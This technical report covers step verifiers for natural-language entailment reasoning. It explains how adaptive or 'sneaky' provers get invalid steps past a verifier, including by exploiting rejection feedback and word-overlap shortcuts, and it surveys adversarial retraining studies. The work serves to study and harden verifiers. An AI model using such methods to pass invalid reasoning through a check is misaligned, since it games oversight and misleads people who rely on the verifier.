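# Retraining step verifiers on the invalid steps that fooled them

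## How a step verifier is fooled and retrained

Language models often answer a question by writing out a chain of short inferences, or steps. A step verifier is a second model that takes the premises and conclusion of one step at a time and accepts or rejects the step. Developers use step verifiers to filter the reasoning that another model, the prover, produces, to steer the prover's search, and to supply a reward when they train it. All of these uses go wrong if the verifier accepts a step that does not follow, which this report calls a fooling step. An obvious remedy is to collect fooling steps, label them as invalid, retrain the verifier with them included, and repeat the process on the retrained verifier. It is much less obvious whether this produces a sound verifier or only one without the weaknesses already found. Most experiments with trained adversaries use mathematics, where a reference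 answer settles who is right, but in ordinary language even "follows" needs to be defined carefully.

### Entailment in ordinary language

Natural-language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The annotation guidelines in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) give the usual three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if the premise does not settle the matter. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the first very large NLI dataset in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowd workers a photo's caption without the photo and asked them to write one new caption for each label. If the original caption describes two dogs running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment,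 a caption about puppies running to catch a stick is neutral, and one about pets sitting on a couch is a contradiction.

These labels are based on what ordinary readers would accept, which is a looser standard than logical proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this standard "entailment by democracy" and objects that it gives no norm for calling an inference wrong. Bowman and colleagues gathered five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs, and all five agreed on only 58% of the pairs. Agreement was weakest on the neutral label.

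A step verifier needs only two verdicts, valid and invalid, because neutral and contradicted conclusions both fail to follow from their premises. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) points out that the neutral label groups unrelated sentences with hypotheses more specific than their premise and inferences that fail because of context rather than meaning. Invalid steps are therefore unlikely to share a single pattern that a classifier could learn.

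An entailment tree chains many such judgements. Its leaves are known facts, each inner node is a conclusion drawn from the nodes directly below it, and the root is the statement to establish. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, the first dataset of these trees, built from grade-school science questions. One of its steps combines a rule (species with similar characteristics may share an ancestor) with a fact (rhinoceroses and horses have similar characteristics) and concludes that rhinoceroses and horses might share an ancestor. The annotators wrote 1,840 trees containing 5,881 steps, spending roughly 20 minutes on each question, and judged each step by whether "a person would typically infer" the conclusion.

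Here is an invented tree with three premises, about a clinic:

- Premise 1: The pharmacist warned the auditor about the missing records.
- Premise 2: Anyone who warns a colleague about missing records has met the reporting duty.
- Premise 3: Nobody who has met the reporting duty can face discipline over the records.
- Step A, from premises 1 and 2: The auditor has met the reporting duty.
- Step B, from step A and premise 3: The auditor cannot face discipline over the records.

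Step B is valid. Step A is invalid because the pharmacist gave the warning and the auditor only received it. In NLI terms, step A is neutral, since the auditor may also have warned somebody but the premises do not establish that. Every word of step A's conclusion appears in its premises, and the correct conclusion, that the pharmacist has met the duty, shares exactly as many words with them. A verifier that relies on word overlap therefore cannot distinguish the two conclusions and will accept both.

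Even the correct conclusion depends on the unstated premise that the auditor is the pharmacist's colleague. Such gaps are normal in everyday reasoning. *VeriCoT* (2025), a system that translates reasoning steps into logical formulas, prompts a language model for missing premises such as "a father is a parent" when a step does not follow from what has already been stated. A verifier for ordinary language has to accept some steps with such gaps but still reject step A.

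Word overlap is a well-documented shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 cases in a standard natural language inference (NLI) training set that support the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its own words, and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 involved a negation that a model could handle with a separate shortcut. They then wrote test pairs on which the rule fails. BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge."

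Newer models depend on the shortcut less, though it still works on the data. A rule that uses only word overlap scores about 72% on the three-answer deduction benchmark in *JustLogic* (2025). When the researchers rescored models on items where the rule doesn't help, the weaker models' scores dropped a lot, while the strongest model, GPT-5.5, lost very little. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) similarly suggests that high overlap may explain language models' good inference scores on metaphorical sentences. So step A is a realistic way to fool a small classifier but is less likely to fool a frontier model, whose weaknesses may be harder to identify.

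### A verifier with manufactured mistakes

The NLProofS system is old by the field's standards but simple enough to show all the parts. In *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) trained one language model to propose the steps of an entailment tree and a separate one to check them. The checker is RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned to classify steps as valid or invalid. It takes the premises in random order, joined to the conclusion, and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

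Step scores combine into a score for the whole tree. Every leaf scores 1, and every other node takes the minimum of its own step's score and the scores of the nodes beneath it. (During search, NLProofS averages the verifier's score for a step with the prover's confidence in it.) Suppose step A in the clinic proof scores 0.9 and step B scores 0.95. The root then scores 0.9, and the auditor is cleared. If step A had scored 0.1, the root would have scored at most 0.1, whatever step B scored. Taking the minimum guards against one bad step in a long proof only if the verifier gives that step a low score.

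The human-written trees in the training data supply plenty of valid steps but no invalid ones, so Yang and colleagues generated invalid ones automatically. They took each valid step and either deleted some of its premises or replaced one with a distractor retrieved from the other available facts using BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. For EntailmentBank, they also used a copy of a premise as the conclusion. For RuleTaker, a dataset of simple template sentences, they negated the conclusion instead.

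This takes little effort and no annotators, but it fixes in advance which mistakes the verifier is trained on. Applied to a correct version of step A, the recipe would delete the sentence about the pharmacist, swap it for another sentence about records, or repeat premise 2 as the conclusion, but it would never replace the pharmacist with the auditor. It may even encourage the overlap shortcut, since deleting a premise usually deletes words that the conclusion shares with it, although the copied premises have the opposite effect. The copies also lead the verifier to learn a mix of validity and usefulness, since Yang and colleagues themselves describe such a step as "technically valid but not useful".

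The manufactured mistakes still helped. The researchers judged 100 generated steps by hand for each of three systems. The share of valid steps was 43% for an earlier system that writes the whole proof in one go, 65% for the NLProofS prover without verifier-guided search, and 77% for the full system. The other 23% of the full system's steps were invalid even though its search used the verifier's scores to avoid invalid steps.

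Later verifiers return more than a score. *SAFE* (2026) checks reasoning that draws on several text passages. For each step, its verifier returns either a pass or an error category, along with a written diagnosis and guidance for correcting the step, which the prover then revises. This feedback helps an honest prover, but it also means that a rejected step comes back revised with the help of the verifier's hints.

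### Soundness, completeness and rates

The terms "complete" and "sound", used to judge a verifier, come from the theory of interactive proofs. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls a verifier complete if some prover can always convince it that the answer is "yes" when it is, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false "yes". For single steps, a verifier is complete if it accepts valid steps, and sound if it accepts no invalid step, whoever or whatever wrote it. A verifier should be judged on both properties, because one that rejects every step is perfectly sound but not complete.

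Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, define soundness as requiring the verifier to give a score of 0 to every possible incorrect solution *z* to every problem *x*. They work on school mathematics and call a solution correct when its final answer is correct, which is a coarser test than checking that each step is valid. Their soundness condition is very demanding because it covers every possible solution. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) calls perfect soundness impractical for neural networks and aims instead for robustness to a limited set of attacks that stay fairly close to what an honest prover would write.

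In practice, then, researchers measure rates. Write β for the share of valid steps that the verifier accepts, and α for its false acceptance rate, the share of invalid steps *from a stated source* that it accepts. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a tidy formula for what acceptance is worth, assuming that the rates hold for the prover in question:

odds that an accepted step is valid = (odds before checking) × β/α

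If a verifier accepts 90% of valid steps (β) and 2% of invalid ones (α), acceptance multiplies the odds that a step is valid by 45. With the same verifier, the share of accepted steps that are valid still depends on the prover. If half of the prover's steps are valid, about 98% of the accepted ones are. If only a tenth are valid, about 83% of the accepted ones are. A sneaky prover, meaning one whose developers reward it for incorrect output that the verifier accepts, may submit no valid steps, in which case every accepted step is invalid.

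### Why 2% is worse than it sounds

A false acceptance rate of 2% on sampled steps looks respectable. But a prover that can see whether a step passed does not have to stop after one rejection. If it submits 50 invalid steps, and each has an independent 2% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. With 10 tries it is 18%, and with 200 it is 98%. Keeping the risk below 5% over 50 tries would take a false acceptance rate of about 0.1%, twenty times lower.

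That calculation assumes the 50 tries are independent. They have to be different steps, since sending step A to the same verifier 50 times mostly reproduces the same verdict. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats repeated checks of one candidate as dependent for this reason, and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise separates drawing new candidates, which is a form of search, from checking one candidate repeatedly. Fifty rewordings of one mistake would also tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one of them passes. An adaptive prover can raise that chance. Once it has found that role swaps get through, it can submit only role swaps, which raises its success rate per try above 2%.

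Honest provers cause a milder version of the same problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) explains that if a system keeps sampling answers until the verifier accepts one, with no limit on the number of samples, the share of correct answers converges to the verifier's precision, the proportion of accepted answers that are right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on programming tasks with incomplete unit tests as the verifier. When they penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

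Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, turn the gap between sampled error and soundness into theorems. Their weaker goal is a low error rate on reasoning drawn from one fixed distribution. If a perfect verifier exists somewhere in a finite set *H* of candidates, then

(1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

labelled examples are enough to get the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, a 2% error and 99% confidence, that comes to about 920 examples, which is cheap. The guarantee lapses, however, as soon as a prover reacts to a rejection by changing the step, because the new step no longer comes from the fixed distribution. The verifier's own feedback causes the shift.

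Their stronger goal is a verifier that, on most problems, accepts no faulty reasoning. A similar number of training problems is enough if the learner has every correct proof of each one and the number of possible steps is finite, so that it can label every incorrect step as a negative example. If there are many correct proofs and the learner sees only one, chosen at random, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to |*H*| instead of its logarithm. Neither condition is realistic for the clinic. A conclusion in English can be almost any sentence, so nobody can list all the wrong ones, but people can look for wrong ones that the current verifier accepts.

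### The loop

That search, repeated, is the loop:

```
M = starting mixture of valid and invalid steps
V = verifier trained on M
repeat:
    F = search for steps that V accepts     # who searches, and how hard?
    L = label each step in F                # who or what decides validity?
    M = M + L                               # how much old, new and valid material?
    V = retrain on M                        # from scratch, or from current weights?
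    measure how often a search fools V      # whose search, and when to stop?
```

Each comment marks a choice, and published versions of the loop differ on nearly all of them. The searcher can be a person, a sneaky prover, a model that corrupts single steps, or the prover already in use. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a model that rewrites correct steps of mathematics solutions into wrong ones. It labels the rewritten steps by automatically comparing them with a reference solution on such things as numbers, nouns and the order of operations. The clinic proof has no reference solution, so somebody has to judge step A, and a wrong judgement becomes a wrong label in the training data.

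A verifier retrained only on the latest exploit may forget earlier ones or begin to reject valid steps that resemble it. Juneja and colleagues train on equal parts correct and corrupted steps, and they draw the corrupted steps from both past and current versions of the adversary. Kim and Lee also keep old material, but they give each round twice the weight of the one before, so after several rounds the newest has just over half the total weight.

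Kim and Lee reset both the verifier and its opponent to their original weights at the start of every retraining round. Juneja and colleagues train the two models in turn without resetting them, giving one model five small updates while the other stays frozen. Because a round can mean either a complete retraining or a few updates, the number of rounds cannot be compared directly across experiments.

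The last line produces the number people tend to quote. If the loop works as intended, the fooling rate falls or each success becomes harder for the opponent to achieve. Kim and Lee saw the second effect: their opponent, a model trained to write convincing arguments for wrong answers, needed more training in the second round than in the first before any of its arguments fooled the verifier. They took this as a sign that the verifier had become more robust.

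If the verifier still accepts valid steps as often as before, such a result has two possible explanations. The verifier may have learned more about validity, and reliance on known shortcuts does shrink in some experiments where people write the fooling examples. Or this particular adversary, limited by its habits and budget, may no longer find steps that fool the verifier. Suppose the clinic's verifier now rejects step A and every other role swap that the prover submits. It may be tracking who warned whom. Or it may have learned to reject sentences in which two people change places, and might still accept "The pharmacist has met the reporting duty" when premise 1 reads "The manager doubts that the pharmacist warned the auditor about the missing records". If the prover never tries that case, the fooling rate is the same under both explanations.

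## Twenty rounds of fooling examples written by people

Between 2019 and 2021, several research teams ran this loop with crowd workers searching for the fooling examples. The classifiers they attacked are now outdated, but the experiments still matter because an entailment classifier does nearly the same job as a step verifier. People are also more flexible adversaries than the automatic recipe in NLProofS, which mostly deleted or swapped premises. Anyone who understood the clinic proof could invent step A, and then a different invalid step once the verifier had learned to reject step A.

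### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset, which researchers still used as a test in 2026. They gave each crowd worker a short passage and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that fit the label but would be misclassified by the current model. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and kept writing until the model erred or the worker ran out of tries (five in the first round, ten after that). Other workers then checked the examples that had fooled the model.

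An ANLI example can fool the model into accepting an invalid step or rejecting a valid one. One passage contrasts melee weapons, for hand-to-hand fighting, with ranged ones, and the model accepted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as entailed. This is a fooling step in this report's sense. Another passage describes a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby pitch, and the model rejected the valid inference that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. ANLI accuracy counts both errors, so it mixes soundness with completeness.

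The target in round 1 was BERT, trained on SNLI (the caption-based dataset of Bowman and colleagues) and MNLI, a similar multi-genre dataset. For rounds 2 and 3, the researchers switched to RoBERTa and added the data from all earlier rounds to its training set. They kept several copies of the model and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The first two rounds used Wikipedia passages. Round 3 added news, fiction, courtroom and debate transcripts, and how-to guides.

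Fooling the model got harder for the workers as the rounds went on. In round 1, 18.3% of their examples fooled the model and passed the check, compared with 8.1% in round 2 and 6.9% on the Wikipedia passages of round 3. The average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4, then to 7.4 on the Wikipedia passages. Most of the drop came between rounds 1 and 2, when the researchers also replaced BERT with a stronger model, so retraining can't explain all of it.

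### Whether old fixes stop new attacks

Each round has its own test set, which contains only confirmed fooling examples. A model trained on one round's data can therefore be tested on the next round's attacks to see whether that data protects it. The training sets are larger (about 17,000, 45,000 and 100,000 examples) and also include attempts that failed to fool the model. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 33%. An asterisk marks the model that the workers were attacking when they wrote that test set.

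| Model and training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data only | 0.0* | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT, plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data only | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa, plus round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3* | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4* |
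| RoBERTa, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

The RoBERTa rows are misleading on rounds 2 and 3. A model scores zero on a test set made only of its own mistakes, however good it is, which is why BERT starts at exactly zero on round 1. RoBERTa does slightly better than zero on its own rounds because each example fooled one randomly chosen copy, and another copy sometimes gets it right. Its round-2 accuracy appears to fall from 24.2% to 19.3% when it learns from round 1, but this doesn't mean the round-1 data hurt the model, because the workers wrote round 2 to fool the retrained model, not its predecessor.

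BERT gives a fairer test of rounds 2 and 3, because people weren't trying to fool it in those rounds. It still starts below chance, presumably because what fools RoBERTa tends to fool BERT too. On the round-3 test, round-1 data adds 0.5 points, round-2 data adds 4.1, and round-3 data adds 12.7, so about three quarters of the improvement came from that round's own data. After training on about 62,000 examples written to fool entailment models in the first two rounds, BERT still scored only about chance on the round-3 test.

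This result is harder to interpret because round 3 has the largest training set and shares its new genres with its own test. The round-2 test avoids the change of genre, since rounds 1 and 2 both use Wikipedia, but it shows a similar pattern, with round-1 data adding 3.7 points and round-2 data adding 12.6. Data from a later round seems to protect against earlier examples better than the reverse, as round-2 data also added 13.1 points on the round-1 test.

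The selection effect can still mislead people who compare new models with the old RoBERTa scores. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) trains a small model that reads sentences as graphs. It scores 57.6%, 48.0% and 44.9% on the three rounds, 16 points behind RoBERTa on round 1 and about level with it on rounds 2 and 3. RoBERTa was the target in rounds 2 and 3, so the smaller gap there may be due in large part to how Nie and colleagues built the test.

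The same experiment also shows that leaving out replay can lower accuracy on the old data. The graph model trained on SNLI and then on ANLI alone, and its SNLI accuracy dropped from 89.2% to 78.2%. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the old and new data together, and its SNLI accuracy stayed at about 92.6%.

### What the writers did and did not fix

Nie and colleagues also ran their models on a set of stress tests, each aimed at one known weakness. Adding the ANLI data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Its accuracy on the word-overlap test went from 67.9% to 67.4%, and its accuracy on negation barely changed. Three rounds of human attacks apparently did not reduce the model's reliance on word overlap, the shortcut that lets step A through.

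The numerical gain probably reflects what the writers chose to attack. In a sample of 500 test-style examples per round, 38% of those from round 1 involved numbers or quantities, often dates and ages. By round 3 that share had fallen to well under 20%, while the share that depended on word meanings had roughly doubled. The writers may have moved on because retraining had repaired the weakness with numbers, or the new genres in round 3 may simply contain fewer dates.

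Researchers train hypothesis-only models, which never see the premise, to measure how well wording alone predicts a dataset's labels. On round 3, RoBERTa scored 44.4% with the premise and 42.8% without it. This comparison somewhat understates the full model's advantage, because the test set consists of examples that had fooled RoBERTa. Still, a model that scores well above chance without the premises has learned something about how crowd workers phrase things, and a step verifier shouldn't rely on that.

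Examples aimed at a 2019 model remain difficult for some much newer ones. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that none of six base models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, exceeded 70% on round 3. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six open models of roughly 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models scored between 45.5 and 61.5 without examples in the prompt and at best 66.8 with them, on a measure that averages performance over the three labels. Models of this size could plausibly serve as verifiers that need little compute. The study did not test frontier models, which may do much better.

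### A fooling rate that fell until the task changed

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran three rounds on detecting offensive messages. An offensive message here corresponds to an invalid step, and it fools the classifier if the classifier marks it as safe. Workers had two tries at each of five messages. From the second round on, they had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. Their average score out of five fell from 4.56 to 2.56 to 1.6.

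The falling scores measured only the classifier's resistance to single messages, the kind it had trained on. When the researchers instead showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply, the average score against the classifier trained on all three rounds went back up to 2.89. One worker answered a person who loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only in context. A step verifier could fail in the same way if its fooling examples all had two short premises and a prover then gave it a step that relied on five.

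The classifiers learned more from the adversarial rounds than extra data alone would have taught them. As a control, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model. On the third round's attacks, the classifier trained on those messages had an F1 score of 13.7 for the offensive class (F1 combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are offensive). The classifier trained on all three adversarial rounds scored 59.9, partly because its training data included examples from the third round.

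The messages also changed. About 18% of the control messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the control messages and 9.8% of the third-round messages. In a hand-labelled sample, first-round attacks relied more on figurative language and facts about the world than the control messages did, and simple word lists would catch few of these attacks.

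Retraining also produced more false alarms on ordinary input. On the Wikipedia comments that the original classifier had learned from, the share of offensive comments caught rose from 81.5% to 86.1% over the three rounds, but the share of flagged comments that were actually offensive fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. A step verifier with the same problem would lose completeness, because it would reject more valid steps. One possible cause is that the safe messages added for retraining came from friendly small talk, so the classifier saw many subtle attacks but few harmless messages that resembled them.

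### A randomised trial with one round

Adversarial and ordinary data can differ because different people wrote them or because the writers saw different passages. To rule out both causes, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool the model BERT, another to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions for each, and marked the answers in the text. The study had 741 question writers and ran for one round.

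Training on adversarial questions improved RoBERTa's accuracy on adversarial tests. After training on 11,300 questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% of the questions in an earlier test set that people had written to fool it, compared with 12.8% after training on the same number of ordinary questions.

On twelve other question-answering datasets, the result mostly reversed. BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones on nine of the twelve, and by more than ten points on six. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, it answered 35.1% of questions exactly after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it. Training on adversarial questions often worked better on DROP, which was also collected adversarially.

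Some of this damage comes from discarding the questions that failed to fool BERT. The researchers built a second adversarial training set of the same size by choosing questions at random from the adversarial group, whether or not they had fooled BERT. On SQuAD, a standard dataset, BERT scored 42.6% when trained on only the successful attacks, 51.9% with the random selection and 56.4% with ordinary questions. So roughly two thirds of the deficit came from keeping only the successes, and the rest from asking people to try to fool BERT.

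Nie and colleagues had found the opposite on ANLI, where verified fooling examples improved RoBERTa much more than the same number of unverified ones. But their test sets contained only fooling examples, which favours training data of the same kind. The trial by Kaushik and colleagues is the better guide for a step verifier that has to judge ordinary reasoning as well as attacks, and it suggests keeping the failed attempts.

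The successful attacks also covered question types unevenly. Each BERT validation set held 1,130 questions. The number beginning with "when" was 148 in the ordinary set, 103 in the random adversarial selection, and only 50 in the set that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus learned not to ask about them. A model trained on these attacks gets little practice with "when" questions, which ordinary users ask often.

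### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

One round is hardly enough to test a loop fairly. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) studied what would happen if people kept writing fooling examples for years. To make this practical, it used only ten paragraphs from old books, on topics such as the nature of sound, experiments on yellow fever and the early life of Michael Faraday. Every hypothesis was about one of these paragraphs and was labelled either entailed or not entailed, a two-way choice like a step verifier's.

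They then ran twenty rounds in three separate arms, with 550 new hypotheses per arm in each round:

- In the no-model arm, workers simply wrote hypotheses.
- In the fixed-model arm, workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed.
- In the updated-model arm, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the data so far.

Each worker could take part in only one arm. In the two adversarial arms, workers earned a bonus if their hypothesis fooled the model and other workers confirmed its label. The fooling rate stayed roughly level against the fixed model and fell against the updated one. By the last round, workers facing the updated model were writing hypotheses such as "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which follows from the Faraday paragraph but requires some counting. In the no-model arm, by contrast, one worker wrote that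 Faraday's mother was named Margaret.

To compare the arms, the researchers needed a test that favoured none of them. Eight people with expertise in the task wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, with no model involved. Crowd workers later rejected 21 of them as unclear. The researchers then retrained the original RoBERTa model on each arm's data, once for every round.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. More ordinary data soon stopped improving accuracy, while more adversarial data kept improving it. After twenty rounds, the model trained on data from the updated-model arm had an accuracy of 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the ordinary arm. The fixed-model arm's accuracy was between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

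People scored 93.2% on the same test, so the best model made more than twice as many errors as they did, even with around 700 training examples for each paragraph. As a verifier, it would be far from sound. If it made errors at the same rate on valid and invalid hypotheses, it would accept about 16% of the invalid ones, and a prover with ten independent tries would get at least one invalid hypothesis past it about 82% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, so the error rate on everyday mistakes would presumably be lower.

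The advantage also appeared when the researchers gave the same data to ALBERT, a newer model that had played no part in the collection. ALBERT started at 69.1% and rose to 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. The order is the same as for RoBERTa, but the gap between the best and worst datasets is about half as large.

### More varied data, with fewer shortcuts

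Wallace and colleagues measured how the three datasets differed, and their figures help explain the late advantage. The last row of the table follows from the label counts they report.

| Property of the dataset | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy without the premise | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
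| Entailed, among high-overlap hypotheses | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Entailed, among all hypotheses | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% |

The updated-model data has the widest vocabulary and the longest sentences, and its examples are the least similar to each other. Its sentence structure also grew more complex from round to round, which didn't happen in the other two arms. The last two rows measure the overlap shortcut. In the ordinary data, a hypothesis that takes more than 90% of its words from the premise is about 13 points more likely to be entailed than an average one. In the updated-model data the difference is only 2 points, so counting shared words barely helps a model.

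The wording alone still reveals a lot about the label. A model that never reads the paragraph gets 69.7% on the updated-model data, where always giving the more common label would score about 55%. Retraining after each round made no difference, since such a model scores just as well on the fixed-model data.

On HANS and MNLI, the models from all three arms performed about as well as each other and as the model they had started from. An improvement on HANS might have been expected, because McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built that test around the overlap shortcut, which helps little in this data. Twenty rounds made RoBERTa better at judging sentences about ten paragraphs, but nothing suggests that it became better at entailment in general. The amount of new data may have been too small, since each arm added about 7,000 examples and the starting model had already seen more than 900,000.

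### Reconciling one round with twenty

These two studies seem to disagree about whether adversarial data is worth collecting largely because they used different tests. Kaushik and colleagues tested on unfamiliar datasets and mostly found harm. The 26% reduction that Wallace and colleagues report is for new sentences about familiar paragraphs, and they also found no benefit on unfamiliar datasets.

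The remaining difference between harm and no effect may come from the starting point. Wallace and colleagues began with a model already trained on ordinary entailment data, whereas the largest losses in the question-answering trial came from training on adversarial questions alone. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 23,100 original questions to the training data, the deficit on BioASQ shrank from about 12 points to 7.

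The crossover after round four is still unexplained, but coverage is the most natural candidate. A few hundred attacks concentrate on whatever the model currently gets wrong, which makes them hard to learn from and unlike the test. Several thousand attacks on the same ten paragraphs cover most of what anyone could ask about them. Wallace and colleagues ended with roughly 700 examples per paragraph, while the BERT training sets in the question-answering trial had about three per passage.

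Retraining the target between rounds is a second possible explanation, since it forces writers to look for something new. It can't be the main one, because the fixed-model arm also overtook ordinary data. On ALBERT, the fixed-model data accounts for 1.5 points of the 2.7-point advantage, and updating the model accounts for the other 1.2.

If coverage is what matters, how much a step verifier gains will depend on the range of premises it has to handle. The clinic might want a verifier that only checks conclusions drawn from its own reporting policy. Its staff could spend twenty rounds trying to fool the verifier on those few pages of rules, and could reasonably expect a gain like the one on the ten paragraphs. A verifier for arbitrary English premises would get perhaps a handful of attempts on any one topic, so its situation would be much closer to the trial where adversarial data did harm.

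An experiment could settle this by running many rounds over thousands of premises and testing on premises that no writer had seen. Wallace and colleagues also call for more premises. The experiment should spend the same amount on adversarial and ordinary examples. In their study, adversarial examples cost about twice as much, so an equal budget would buy about twice as many ordinary ones, though the accuracy of the model trained on ordinary examples had levelled off by then.

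### Language models in place of the writers

Paying people for such an experiment would be expensive. The single round in the question-answering trial took seven months and cost about $50,000, including pilot studies. Recent work on inference data therefore tends to use language models instead of human writers.

*VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to write hypotheses. It keeps a hypothesis only if a small RoBERTa classifier gets it wrong and three other language models all agree with the intended label. It then retrains the classifier on a mixture of these and ordinary examples. The classifier's reported accuracy on ANLI rises from 75.0% to 81.0%.

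The starting figure is hard to reconcile with other work. The classifier was trained only on SNLI, and Nie and colleagues measured 31.1% on ANLI for a larger RoBERTa trained on both SNLI and MNLI. A follow-up, *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), sorts the failures into clusters and learns which clusters to train on, yet its headline results match the earlier system's to the second decimal place on all three datasets. Until somebody explains these figures, they are weak evidence that automatic writers can do what people did.

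Two smaller studies test more directly whether such training generalises. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) trained a small question-answering model on data that included one type of attack, a distracting sentence added to the passage. The best balance came when 10% or 20% of the mixture was adversarial. Performance collapsed at 30% and above, apparently because the model was learning the features of that particular attack, so the researchers added other kinds, such as swapped names and negations.

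*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) uses entailment pairs that a language model edited to change the correct label. After adversarial training, the average error rate over six types of edit fell from 16.8% to 9.4% on the original collection of edited pairs, but only from 15.0% to 12.1% on a newly generated collection. The edits closest to step A turn an entailed hypothesis into a neutral one. Errors on these edits fell by more than half on the original collection and by about a fifth on the new one.

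## Deciding whether a fooling step is really invalid

The verifier has already accepted every candidate fooling step, so it can't decide which of them are invalid. Each round of the loop needs a separate method that can correctly judge the steps that the verifier gets wrong. This method can be much slower and more expensive than the verifier, because it checks only the steps that the search finds, while a verifier may run hundreds of times on a single question. Developers can use human labellers, a known final answer, a stronger model or a formal proof checker. All of these make mistakes on steps written in ordinary language, and small error rates do more damage here than in most labelling work.

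### When people disagree about what follows

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, asked five annotators to label each step in about 1,200 language-model answers to questions on general knowledge, sports and rough estimation. The annotators agreed only moderately on the logical steps, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). Eighteen percent of the answers had at least one step on which no three annotators chose the same label.

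Calculations or units caused trouble in 42% of the disputed logical steps, unclear references in 31%, and an earlier invalid inference in 29%. Whether an earlier invalid inference makes a later step invalid depends partly on how "invalid" is defined. In the clinic proof, step B follows from its premises, but one of them is the false conclusion of step A. A labeller without clear instructions could reasonably mark step B valid or invalid.

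Better instructions remove some of this disagreement. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) rated entailment-tree steps written by GPT models. They scored from 1 to 5 how relevant and non-redundant each premise was, and how far the premises together supported the conclusion, instead of asking whether the step was valid. A list of more than 30 conditions tied these ratings together. Pairs of annotators agreed on 79% of the steps, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier datasets with looser instructions. The annotators were four of the researchers, so hired labellers would probably agree less often.

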